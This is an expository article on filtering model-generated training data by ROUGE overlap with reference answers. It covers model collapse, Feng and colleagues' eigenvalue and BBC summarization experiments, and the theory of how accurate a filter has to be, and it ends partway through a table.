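# Filtering synthetic training data by similarity to reference answers

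## Synthetic training data and how it is scored against reference answers

Synthetic training data is text that a language model writes and developers use to train that model or a new one. In the simplest arrangement, the inputs are real (news articles, exam questions, programming tasks) and a model, called the generator, writes the outputs (summaries, answers, programs). Some of those outputs are bad, so developers often filter them before training. One way is to compare each output with a reference answer, which is a human-written or known correct output for the same input. The developers then train on the closest matches and discard the rest.

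Developers use model-written training data to save money and to make up for a shortage of good human text. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a replacement for expensive human annotation, and adds that generated text now ends up in training sets anyway because so much of it is on the web. According to *RePro* (2025), good human text has become a bottleneck for building larger models, whereas a generator can produce as much text as its owner will pay for.

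Synthetic training datasets can now contain trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. About 10 trillion of the training tokens in *K2-Horizon* (2026) are synthetic. The recipe in *It's All Training* (2026) uses only synthetic text.

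Most synthetic training data is never compared with reference answers. *K2-Horizon* did not check its synthetic mathematics against known solutions or run its synthetic code, and it deliberately kept examples with mistakes for variety. It removed only gross defects such as truncated outputs and endless loops. Filtering by reference is practical for tasks narrow enough that people have already collected the answers, such as summarization, question answering and mathematics.

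### Model collapse

The best-known warning about training on model-written text is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2024). The paper describes "model collapse" as a degenerative process in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original data. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary far less.

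When each model trains on the previous model's output, much of the loss of variety comes from ordinary sampling. Suppose a phrase occurs in one text out of a thousand, and each generation trains on a thousand texts. The chance that a generation's training set doesn't contain the phrase is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If each model copies the frequencies in its training set, a phrase that drops out once never returns, and after enough generations only one kind of text remains. Shumailov and colleagues describe two other sources of error that compound this one. A model may be too limited to represent the data, and the training procedure may fit the data imperfectly.

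They also ran the experiment on a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m. Fine-tuning on real Wikipedia text lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. They then cut the training set into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write a continuation for each block, trained the next generation on the continuations, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original data, the later models' perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse. The decline was minor when they mixed a random 10% of the original data back in at every generation. They didn't filter the generated text in either version, and the paper's claim is about "indiscriminate" use of such text.

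Newspapers and some industry figures took the result to mean that synthetic data ruins models in general. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, objected that researchers had not agreed on a definition of collapse. They annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions. Under some, any rise in error on real data is collapse, while others require the error to rise without limit. Several are based instead on changes in the output, such as vanishing variety, lost rare cases or invented material. One concerns how much a model gains from additional data.

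The differences have led to disputes. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but a second team looked at the same plot and disagreed because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues' main point is that error on real data stays bounded if synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data, a result they credit to several earlier papers. In the experiments with alarming results, each generation's outputs replace all earlier data. They think this is unrealistic for models trained on the web, because existing web data isn't deleted after a training run. They also point out that total collapse is slow. In the copying model above, the expected number of generations before only one kind of text remains grows in proportion to the size of the training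 set times the entropy (roughly, the variety) of the original data, which comes to trillions of generations for web-sized corpora. They forecast that models will not fail catastrophically but will lose some rare material, though how much and how fast is unclear.

This is persuasive about the web, but less reassuring about a team that retrains one model on its own filtered outputs, because such a team can easily recreate the replacement setting on a small dataset. Synthetic data can also do harm in a single round of training. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on mixtures of human and synthetic text. As the synthetic share grew, average perplexity over eleven text collections rose from about 21 to about 52. They call this "non-iterative" collapse, which again broadens the meaning of "collapse".

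Later work has narrowed the claim about model collapse but has not settled the definition. *Context Collapse* (2026) counts at least eight definitions in use and picks two of them, error that grows without limit and variance that shrinks to zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes measuring how likely a single chain of training runs is to end up far from the truth, arguing that developers care about the one chain they can run rather than an average over many. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from each other and proves that a model trained only on another model's outputs can avoid collapse if that other model draws only on stable sources.

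Average scores can also mask model collapse. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated synthetic data and examined its skills on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Skills that were already strong improved, while weak ones got worse.

The strong version of the 2024 warning, that training on model-written data must ruin a model, has not held up, but the milder version has. *K2-Horizon* reports that, at trillions of tokens, synthetic data easily falls into a few repetitive patterns, and that variety was the main constraint on its design. In its broadest use, "model collapse" covers any loss of performance or variety from training on model-written data, so a claim that a method prevents it means little unless the reader knows which loss was measured.

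### Generating, filtering and retraining

Filtering is one proposed remedy. Feng and colleagues observe that, for both people and machines, telling good examples from bad ones is easier than writing good ones. If that is right, even a mediocre generator is useful as long as something else selects the good examples from its output.

1. Collect inputs, each with a reference answer.
2. Have the generator write one or more outputs for every input.
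3. Score each output against its reference and keep those that score well.
4. Train a model on the inputs together with the outputs that survived.

The trained model can then become the generator, and each pass through steps 2 to 4 is a round. The selection rate is the share of synthetic examples that the filter keeps. Papers also call the filter a verifier, a pruner or a selector. An oracle filter is one that has access to the reference answers, though its choices may still be wrong.

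In symbols, step 4 looks for a model $f$ that makes the following average small:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y'_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y'_i$ is the generator's output for it, and $\ell$ is the penalty for predicting something other than $y'_i$. The filter sets $q_i$ to 1 for examples it keeps and 0 for those it drops. The reference answer $y_i$ is not in the formula and only helps to set $q_i$. If the reference contains a fact that the generator's output lacks, the model being trained cannot learn that fact from the example.

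There are two ways to choose which outputs to keep, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean. The first is to generate several outputs for the same input and keep the best. Feng and colleagues measured how much this could improve accuracy on a mathematical task. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices (a set of numbers that characterizes each matrix), and counted a prediction as correct if it came within 1% of the true values. When the model took the most likely continuation at each step, it was right 20.2% of the time. The researchers then had it keep 50 candidate answers per matrix. Choosing the candidate that the model rated most probable gave 19.2% accuracy, while choosing the one closest to the true answer gave 60.4%. The candidates therefore included a correct answer much more often than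 the model's own probabilities could identify one. The 60.4% is an upper limit, because selecting candidates this way requires knowing the true answer.

The alternative is to generate one output per input, rank all the input-output pairs in the dataset by score, and keep the highest-scoring pairs. Feng and colleagues did this when they retrained Llama-2, another Meta model, on its own news summaries.

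Suppose a developer can generate 8,000 summaries and wants to keep one in eight. Best-of-eight selection generates eight summaries for each of 1,000 articles and keeps the highest-scoring summary of each article. Ranking across the dataset generates one summary for each of 8,000 articles and keeps the 1,000 that score highest. Some references are easier to match than others. For example, there are fewer ways to summarize a football result than a long feature. Ranking across the dataset therefore changes the mix of articles as well as the quality of the summaries. Best-of-eight selection doesn't change the mix, but it keeps a poor summary whenever all eight are poor.

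### Scoring an output by its overlap with the reference

For summaries the usual score is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 in *ROUGE: A package for automatic evaluation of summaries*. It rests on two simple ratios. Precision is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the output. Each is easy to satisfy alone. An output that consists of the single word "the" has perfect precision against almost any English reference, and an output that contains the whole dictionary has near-perfect recall. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

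$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

ROUGE-1 applies this to single words and ROUGE-2 to bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent words. In general, ROUGE-N works on n-grams, sequences of n adjacent words. Write $N(g, \text{ref})$ and $N(g, \text{out})$ for the number of times an n-gram $g$ occurs in the reference and in the output. Then

$$M_n = \sum_{g} \min\{N(g,\text{ref}),\,N(g,\text{out})\}$$

$$R_n = \frac{M_n}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}, \qquad P_n = \frac{M_n}{\text{n-grams in the output}}$$

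The minimum stops an output from earning extra credit by repeating a word. If "library" occurs once in the reference, an output that contains it ten times gets credit for one match. Lin's original measure was recall, which is the R in ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation). *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) points out that recall alone may not penalise an overlong summary. Precision, however, favours short summaries that leave things out. Many papers therefore report F1.

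ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of this subsequence divided by the length of the reference, precision is its length divided by the length of the output, and F1 combines the two as before. All these scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

If the reference is "The council voted to close the library", the output "The council voted not to close the library" is false. Seven of its eight words match the seven words of the reference, so precision is 7/8, recall is 7/7, and F1 is 0.93. For ROUGE-2, the reference has six bigrams and the output has seven. Five match, because the added "not" breaks up only "voted to", so precision is 5/7, recall is 5/6, and F1 is 0.77.

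The true output is "Councillors agreed that the town library will shut". Only "the" and "library" match the reference, so precision is 2/8, recall is 2/7, and F1 is 0.27. No bigram matches, so ROUGE-2 is zero.

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The council voted not to close the library" (false) | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| "Councillors agreed that the town library will shut" (true) | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |

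A filter that keeps the higher-scoring summary keeps the false one, which scores much higher. Researchers sometimes delete very common words before computing ROUGE, which makes the problem worse because standard lists of such words include "not". With "not" removed, the false summary gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score of 1.

Word overlap treats every word as equally important, so a word that reverses the meaning lowers the score no more than an extra adjective does. It gives no credit for synonyms. ROUGE-1 also ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" is a perfect match for "the man bit the dog". The calculation doesn't use the source article, so an accurate detail missing from the reference lowers precision as much as an invented one. The library example is contrived, because generators do not usually go wrong by adding a "not" to an otherwise perfect copy of the reference. How well overlap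 tracks quality across thousands of ordinary outputs has to be measured.

Several other scores do the same job.

**BLEU**, which comes from machine translation, averages the precision of n-grams, usually one to four words long, and penalizes outputs shorter than the reference. The false library summary gets 0.5 and the true one gets 0. BLEU gives especially low scores to short answers. *Med-U1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical case in which the reference was a full sentence putting the usual weight ratio of fetus to placenta at about 6:1. The model answered with only the ratio and scored 0.01.

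**BERTScore** compares words by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words in context, so "shut" can count as similar to "close". On *BALSAM* (2025), a benchmark for Arabic, BERTScore agreed with human ratings better than ROUGE or BLEU did, but average agreement was low for all three. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses a separate model to rate how similar machine-written peer reviews are in meaning to experts' reviews.

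**Exact match** accepts an output only if it is identical to the reference, perhaps after some cleanup. It suits multiple-choice letters, dates and short facts, but not summaries.

**Numerical tolerance** accepts a number within a set margin of the right one, and the size of that margin strongly affects the score. In the eigenvalue experiment, the same single predictions were 66.9% correct with a margin of 2%, 20.2% with 1% and 2.4% with 0.5%.

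Summarization researchers have long selected text by its overlap with a reference and called the result an "oracle". *Enumeration of Extractive Oracle Summaries* (Hirao, Nishino and colleagues, 2017) defines an oracle summary as the set of sentences from the source document that gets the highest possible ROUGE score against the references, within a length limit. Finding one requires the references. Researchers used oracle summaries mostly to measure the best possible performance of a system that only copies sentences, but some also trained summarizers on them. Hirao and colleagues doubted the quality of that training data because earlier teams had found their oracles with shortcuts that often missed the true maximum, and because several different summaries can tie for the top score. Both objections are about how well ROUGE was maximized, not whether it is a good measure.

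### How far ROUGE agrees with human readers

*References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used three datasets in which several people had summarized the same document, and scored each person's summary against the others'. Average ROUGE-L was between 25 and 29 out of 100, which suggests that resemblance to a good summary is not a reliable sign of quality. On the news dataset SummEval, ROUGE-1 scores for different people's summaries of the same article spanned about 35 points on average. Whether an output passes a filter can therefore depend a good deal on who wrote the reference.

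The researchers also compared the scores with human ratings. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated summaries of 48 documents from twelve genres for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Some of the summaries were written by people and the rest by four language models. Across the models' individual summaries, ROUGE correlated weakly or not at all with the ratings. The correlation was somewhat higher on SummEval, where the summaries came from older and weaker systems.

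ROUGE ranked whole systems better than single summaries on SummEval, because averaging over many summaries helps. This gives some support for using ROUGE to compare models on a test set, but a filter can't benefit from averaging because it accepts or rejects each example separately.

The study is small, and its modern summaries were nearly all good, with average ratings above 4 out of 5. Any score looks bad when the outputs differ little in quality. ROUGE is probably better at separating terrible outputs from decent ones than decent ones from excellent ones, so it would be more useful with a weak generator than with a strong one. Measures also tend to become less informative once people select by them, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

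A larger and newer study supports the same conclusion. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 automatic scores against human ratings on seven datasets. ROUGE-L agreed moderately with the ratings on news but poorly on long documents. However, the paper describes its evaluation as reference-free, so its figures are weaker evidence about comparison with a human-written answer.

In question answering, ROUGE usually errs by rejecting correct answers. For *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), three annotators labelled 200 answers that Mistral-7B had given to real search queries. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if its ROUGE-L score was below 0.3, a common convention. This caught 96% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong, but only 40% of the answers it flagged were wrong. A language model acting as judge caught just as many, and 74% of the answers it flagged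 were wrong. The researchers had picked the sample to include many cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary data. A filter with the same weakness would let few false answers through but would discard many correct ones because of their wording.

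## What one round of selection by ROUGE achieved

A score that agrees only loosely with human readers may still pick useful training data, because a filter can improve a dataset on average while misjudging many single examples. Feng and colleagues tested this in two experiments, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. In the first, the generator solved a numerical problem and a computer could check every answer. In the second, it summarized news articles and the oracle filter relied only on ROUGE-1. Without the filter, both experiments led to what the researchers call model collapse, meaning that the model trained on synthetic data performed worse than the generator that wrote the data.

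### Predicting eigenvalues

The generator in the first experiment was the small transformer that predicts the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. The researchers trained it on 200,000 random matrices with their true eigenvalues, and it learned to write the five eigenvalues of a new matrix to three significant digits. The 1% margin applies to the sum of the five errors as a share of the combined size of the true eigenvalues.

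The candidate answers came from beam search. At each step, the program extends each of the k partial answers it has kept with every possible next token, then keeps the k most probable results. With k = 1, this is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The table shows how often the candidate closest to the reference answer was correct, how often the model's most probable candidate was correct, and how well a new model did after training on the closest candidates. All figures are percentages.

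| Candidates per matrix | Closest candidate correct | Model's favourite correct | New model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 34.9 | 19.7 | 19.0 |
| 10 | 43.1 | 19.5 | 22.7 |
| 25 | 53.2 | 19.3 | 28.7 |
| 50 | 60.4 | 19.2 | 33.4 |

Each doubling of the number of candidates adds roughly six to eight points to the accuracy of the candidate closest to the reference, while the candidate the model ranks highest gets slightly less accurate. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) call this difference the generation-verification gap. They define it as the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, minus the share for which the selection method picks a correct one. With 50 candidates, the gap here is 41 points. According to Saad-Falcon and colleagues, such gaps are common in mathematics,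 coding and scientific reasoning.

Some of the gap is probably luck, so it doesn't show that the model can work out the right answer and only fails to identify it. Fifty slightly different guesses at the same five numbers will often include one within a 1% margin. The experiment also tried only one way of recognizing a good answer, the probability the model assigns to it, so we don't know whether a model trained to check answers would do better.

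For training, it doesn't matter much whether the generator found a good answer by skill or by luck, as long as the filter can pick it out. The last column of the table comes from the paper's first version, from June 2024. Feng and colleagues trained new models from scratch on a million synthetic examples each and reported the best of five runs. Without selection, the new model was right 14.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the generator, even though it was trained on five times as many examples. Choosing the best of five candidates nearly closed the gap, and with ten or more candidates the new model beat the generator.

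They also tried the simpler method of generating one answer per matrix and discarding the bad ones. The error margin they allowed when filtering made a large difference. A model trained on a million answers within 2% of the truth was right 20.2% of the time at the 1% margin, the same as the generator. Training on 12 million such answers raised accuracy to 26.3%. Training on 12 million answers within 1% of the truth raised it to 50.1%, and at the 2% margin the same model was right 95.1% of the time, up from the generator's 66.9%.

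This is an impressive gain from a generator that fails four times out of five. It happened because the filter gave the new model 12 million examples, 60 times as many as the generator had, with answers within 1% of the truth, which is almost as good as exact. The filter needed the true eigenvalues to check those answers. Since a computer can calculate them for any matrix, the new model could also have been trained on them directly.

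For the conference version, Feng and colleagues deliberately used filters that kept every correct answer but also let through a fixed share of the wrong ones, from none to all. They trained on 1, 5 and 10 million examples and averaged the results over five runs. Without filtering, the new model was worse than the generator even when trained on 10 million examples, 50 times the size of the generator's own training set. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy, and the noisier filters gave results in between.

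With 10 million examples, the new model outperformed the generator once the filter let through no more than about 54% of the wrong answers. The researchers connect this turning point with a theoretical threshold called the breakdown point. If the generator is right a fifth of the time, such a filter leaves a training set in which only about a third of the answers are correct. However, many of the wrong answers it let through were only slightly off, since nearly 60% of the generator's wrong greedy answers were within 2% of the truth. The same tolerance may not apply to worse errors, such as a summary that reports the wrong election result.

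The gains also depended on starting with a fresh model. In an appendix, the researchers continued training existing models on a million examples and scored them at the 2% margin. Training the generator on its own filtered answers lowered its accuracy from about 66% to 61.8%, although a fresh model trained on the same kind of data reached 72.1%. Training on the best of 50 candidates raised the generator's accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 84.0% for a fresh model. A stronger model fell from 93% to 87.3% on the same data. The generator has little to learn from its own correct greedy answers because it already writes them, and training on filtered data can apparently make a model worse if the model is already better than the data.

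### Summarizing BBC news

The news experiment used the English part of XL-Sum, a collection of BBC articles with about 307,000 training examples and 11,500 test examples. BBC editors open most articles with a bold paragraph of one or two sentences that gives the main story. Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2021) built the collection by removing this paragraph and using it as the reference summary for the rest of the article.

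These references are good summaries but hard to match. Hasan and colleagues had professional annotators check a sample of about 250 pairs per language. In English, more than 99% of the references conveyed what the article was about and none contradicted it, but 37% contained something a reader could not infer from the article, usually a small detail such as a first name, a job title or the full form of an acronym. About 32% of the words in the English references don't occur in the article, so a summarizer cannot reach a high ROUGE-1 score by copying, and scores around 0.3 are normal.

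Feng and colleagues created the generator by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 12.5% of the training pairs, or roughly 38,000. It then wrote one summary, by greedy decoding, for every article in the training set, including those it had been tuned on. The researchers ranked the summaries and kept the top 12.5%, 25% or 50% (about 38,000, 77,000 or 153,000 examples). They then fine-tuned the original Llama-2 for one pass on the kept examples and measured the average ROUGE-1 of its summaries on the test articles.

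The researchers compared four rules for choosing which summaries to keep. Two of the rules kept the summaries with the lowest perplexity. One, which the researchers call self-selection, measured perplexity with the generator itself. The other used Llama-3, a newer Meta model that they had tuned on all of XL-Sum. The tuned Llama-3 summarized better than the generator, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.345.

| Rule for keeping a summary | Test score of the retrained model |
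|---|---|
| Highest ROUGE-1 against the reference (the oracle filter) | Above the generator at all three rates; at 12.5%, above a model trained on all the human summaries |
| Lowest perplexity under the generator (self-selection) | Above the generator |
| Lowest perplexity under the tuned Llama-3 | About the same as chance |
| Chance | Below the generator with the same amount of data; nearly level with more |

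Most strikingly, a model trained on an eighth of the synthetic summaries scored higher than one trained on eight times as many human summaries. The differences are small in absolute terms. The researchers plotted the scores on a scale from 0.29 to 0.34 but didn't print the exact values. If two texts have 20 words each, one more matching word raises the score by 0.05, the full width of that scale.

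The comparison with the generator is also a little uneven. The researchers trained the generator with a learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts a model) that started at 0.00005 and then fell, but trained the later models at a constant 0.00002. This difference could explain some of the shortfall they attribute to collapse. It doesn't affect the comparison between the four rules, because those models all had the same settings, and the oracle filter clearly beat chance in that comparison.

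### Why the filtered summaries beat the human ones

One plausible explanation is that the BBC references contain many details that a model could not work out from the article. A model trained on them may learn to guess such details. A synthetic summary that closely matches its reference consists mostly of words that a model produced from the article, so it may teach the task more clearly than the original reference does.

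Similar evidence comes from work on legal summarization that did not use a reference filter. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) reports that small models learned more from summaries by Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, than from summaries by legal experts or by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The Qwen summaries also had lower perplexity under the small models before training, which means they were closer to what the small models would have written anyway. This may have made them easier to learn from, but the evidence is a correlation, and the Qwen summaries may have differed from the others in other ways.

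The choice of articles may matter as much as the choice of summaries. Because each article had only one summary, the oracle filter could only pick articles whose summaries were close to the reference. These would tend to be stories with one obvious main fact, and perhaps also stories whose references the generator had already seen in its own training. To help separate the two effects, the researchers could have trained a model on the human summaries of the articles that the filter selected. If that model had done just as well, the benefit would have come from the articles. They did not make this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better summaries.

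A third possibility is that the filtered model improved only at scoring well on ROUGE-1. The researchers used the same score to choose the training data and to grade the result, a problem known as metric interference. A model trained on summaries that share many words with the references could pick up habits that raise this overlap without making its summaries more useful.

The filtered model needed only an eighth of the data and training compute, as the first version of the paper emphasized, but only in the final training run. The filter used the human summary of every article in the training set, so the method saved no human labels. It did not clearly save compute overall either. The researchers estimated that generating the synthetic summaries took about a day on their four GPUs, while a training pass over the whole dataset took about six hours.

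### Why Llama-3 chose badly and the generator chose well

Llama-3 was the better summarizer, but the summaries it picked were no more useful for training than a random sample. Feng and colleagues concluded on their conference poster that "a better model is not necessarily a better verifier."

Feng and colleagues base their explanation on the theoretical part of their paper, where the generator and filter are both simple classifiers and the filter drops every example whose label it disagrees with. How well the filter works depends on the accuracy of both classifiers and how strongly they are correlated. The researchers think Llama-3 is too weakly correlated with Llama-2, which wrote the summaries, to sort them well. In the June 2024 version, they advised developers without an oracle to start with the best available model as a filter, then look for a strong model that is correlated with the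 generator.

This account is less convincing than the result itself. Under the theory, a filter identical to the generator would agree with every label the generator wrote and remove nothing, so self-selection should have been useless. Yet it was the better of the two perplexity rules. The researchers also estimated a breakdown point for each filter, and the estimates were in line with the scores of the retrained models. But they computed those estimates from the ROUGE-1 scores of the summaries each filter kept, so a low value for Llama-3 confirms that it chose poorly by this measure but does not explain why. The experiment also involved only one pair of models, so it is better evidence that a strong model can be a poor filter than that strong models usually are.

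For self-selection the researchers have a separate explanation, which is stronger in outline than the correlation story.

 

Using the eigenvalue model to select among several answers to the same matrix did not help. Llama-2, however, ranked summaries of different articles, so its ranking selected inputs as well as outputs. Feng and colleagues argue that this shifted the mix towards articles that are easy to learn from, and that the pool of articles was larger than the generator's original training set. Random selection drew on the same pool and did not beat the generator, so the choice of articles must also have mattered.

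Later work on reasoning problems fits the idea of easy examples. In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026), a student model learned more from worked solutions to which it assigned low perplexity than from high-perplexity or randomly chosen ones. But low perplexity is not enough by itself, since the student's own solutions had the lowest perplexity. The paper's method instead has the student choose among continuations written by a stronger teacher, so that the examples are learnable but still contain something new.

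### What the summaries looked like

The experiment included no human ratings. Apart from ROUGE-1 scores, the only evidence of quality is the summaries from every model that the researchers printed for two test articles. One article reports that the International Monetary Fund will add the Chinese yuan to its basket of reserve currencies. The models trained with the oracle filter and with self-selection both reported this. The model trained on Llama-3's picks wrote "2015 was a good year for China's currency", and the model trained without selection was just as vague. The oracle filter plainly helped here, and the researchers say the model trained without selection collapsed into clichés.

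The other article is about the 2020 parliamentary election in Sri Lanka. According to the reference, President Gotabaya Rajapaksa has declared victory. The oracle-filtered and self-selection models wrote the same single sentence, which names the winner as "70-year-old Gotabaya Rajapaksa" and calls his victory a landslide. This is far better than the unfiltered model's list of seat counts, several of them wrong, and better than the output of the Llama-3-filtered model, which wrongly described the vote as a presidential election.

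But the article doesn't give Rajapaksa's age, which was 71. If hyphenated words and possessives count as single words, the sentence shares 8 of its 13 words with the 13-word reference, for a ROUGE-1 of 0.62. Without the invented age it would score 0.64, so the error would make little difference to a filter or a test that uses ROUGE-1. Two examples cannot show how common such inventions were, or whether the oracle filter made them more or less frequent. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of each model's summaries against the articles.

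The researchers also stopped after one round of generating, filtering and retraining. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), Yi, Liu and colleagues later ran a similar news experiment for 15 rounds with a much smaller model, again using ROUGE-1 both to filter the data and to test the model.

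## How accurate a filter has to be

Any practical filter lets some bad examples through. Feng and colleagues worked out how many are tolerable in a training set for a simplified problem where every label is either right or wrong. The number depends on how often the generator is wrong and how much more often the filter keeps a correct example than a wrong one.

### The breakdown point

Suppose the task is to sort news articles into sport and politics, with equal numbers of each. Each article is represented as a list of numbers, or a point in a high-dimensional space, and the two classes form two clouds of points (a Gaussian mixture). The generator labels each article and is wrong with probability $p$. The filter keeps a correctly labelled article with probability $\phi$ and a wrongly labelled one with probability $\psi$. These probabilities are the same for both classes, and each filtering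 decision is independent of the others. A linear classifier, which separates the classes with a flat boundary, then trains on the articles that remain.

Of all the articles, a share $\phi(1-p)$ survive with the right label and a share $\psi p$ survive with the wrong one. The breakdown point $p^*$ is the error rate at which these shares are equal, so that half of the kept labels are wrong:

$$\phi(1-p^*) = \psi p^* \quad\Rightarrow\quad p^* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

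Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the trained classifier has 100% accuracy if $p$ is below $p^*$ and 0% if $p$ is above it. Accuracy here means agreement with the best possible classifier, which makes some mistakes where the clouds overlap.

A filter that keeps 90% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones has a breakdown point of 1/(1 + 0.3/0.9), or 0.75. If the generator mislabels 60% of 1,000 articles, the filter keeps 360 correct labels and 180 wrong ones. Two thirds of the training set is then correct, and training succeeds. If the generator mislabels 80%, the filter keeps 180 correct labels and 240 wrong ones, and training fails.

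$p^*$ is 0.5 without a filter and 1 with a filter that never keeps a wrong label. If the generator's error rate is $p$, an imperfect filter has to keep correct examples at more than $p/(1-p)$ times the rate at which it keeps wrong ones. This threshold is 4 for a generator that is wrong 80% of the time, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%.

The breakdown point depends only on the ratio of $\psi$ to $\phi$, so a filter can throw away most of the good examples without lowering it. Suppose half of the labels are wrong. A filter that keeps 90% of the correct labels and 10% of the wrong ones classifies 90% of them correctly, and its breakdown point is 0.9. A stricter filter that keeps 30% of the correct labels and 1% of the wrong ones classifies only about 65% correctly, but its breakdown point is 0.97. Feng and colleagues write on their conference poster that $p^*$ "does not simply follow verifier accuracy".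 This makes ROUGE more useful as a filter in question answering, where it mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, because a generator can always produce more examples to replace the ones it wastes.

### Why the theory predicts all or nothing

*Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar model whose formulas make it easier to see why a training set with 51% correct labels can be as good as a perfect one. The classifier gives each article a score and picks the class by its sign. On average, the size of the score is proportional to $\phi(1-p) - \psi p$, the surplus of correct labels over wrong ones. A small positive surplus shrinks the scores but doesn't change their signs. If the surplus is negative, every sign flips and the classifier learns to pick the wrong class.

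This needs unlimited data, because otherwise chance can outweigh a small surplus. If a single label is decided by majority vote and each vote has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 63% of the time with 11 votes, about 84% with 101, and about 99.9% with 1,001. El Firdoussi and colleagues found the same breakdown point as Feng and colleagues, but with limited data the accuracy falls smoothly through it. In their example, where $\phi$ is 0.8 and $\psi$ is 0.3, accuracy falls to that of a coin toss at an error rate of 0.73.

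They also tested filters while training a language model, Falcon 2-11B, to prefer safe responses. They added up to 35,000 synthetic pairs of responses to 5,000 human ones, after randomly swapping the safe and less safe responses in 10% or 50% of the synthetic pairs. One simulated filter kept 90% of the correct pairs and 20% of the swapped ones. Another kept half of each, which is no better than chance. Across this and their smaller experiments, good filtering made synthetic data steadily more useful as the amount grew. With poor filtering, performance dropped, and any benefit appeared only with very large amounts of data.

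The theory probably overstates how accurate a filter has to be when a task has more than two possible answers. With two classes, all the wrong labels for an article are the same. With ten classes and mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the right label is still the most common as long as it makes up more than 10% of the kept labels. The eigenvalue experiment fits this. Its generator was wrong about 80% of the time, so under the formula a filter could let through at most 25% of the wrong answers, but the new model beat the generator even when the filter let through about 54%.

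The required accuracy also depends on whether a model follows the majority label or reproduces the mix of labels. In the failing example above, the filter raised the share of correct labels from 20% to 43%. A linear classifier fails on such data, but a model that reproduced the mix would be right more than twice as often as the generator. Any filter with $\phi$ greater than $\psi$ improves such a model.

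The same condition appears in reinforcement learning, where a model tries a problem several times and training raises the probability of the answers a checker accepts. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in a mathematical model that if $\phi$ is greater than $\psi$ and some attempts are correct, accuracy keeps rising whatever the starting error rate, and checker errors only slow the rise. They also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python using a checker that made random errors. The model improved when $\phi$ was greater than $\psi$ and got worse when $\phi$ was smaller.

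### When the errors have a pattern

The theory's weakest assumption is that it doesn't matter which examples are mislabeled. The proof treats any two articles from the same class as equally similar, so only the number of mistakes matters. Yi and colleagues object that this ignores how a real generator's outputs depend on its inputs. The generator's mistakes come from what it has failed to learn, so it repeats them on the same kinds of input.

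A filter's accuracy can completely change the result. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) studies a setting where the generator, the filter and the truth are all flat boundaries through a single round cloud of inputs. The filter keeps an example when it agrees with the generator's label. A boundary's error rate is its angle from the true boundary divided by 180 degrees, so a generator tilted by 36 degrees is wrong 20% of the time.

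With unlimited data, the trained model's boundary ends up halfway between the generator's and the filter's. This follows from symmetry, since swapping the generator and the filter would leave the kept examples unchanged. The table shows the results for different filters.

| Filter | Filter's error | $\phi$ | $\psi$ | $p^*$ | Trained model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 20% |
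| Tilted 18° the same way as the generator | 10% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 15% |
| Tilted 18° the opposite way | 10% | 0.875 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| Perfect | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10% |

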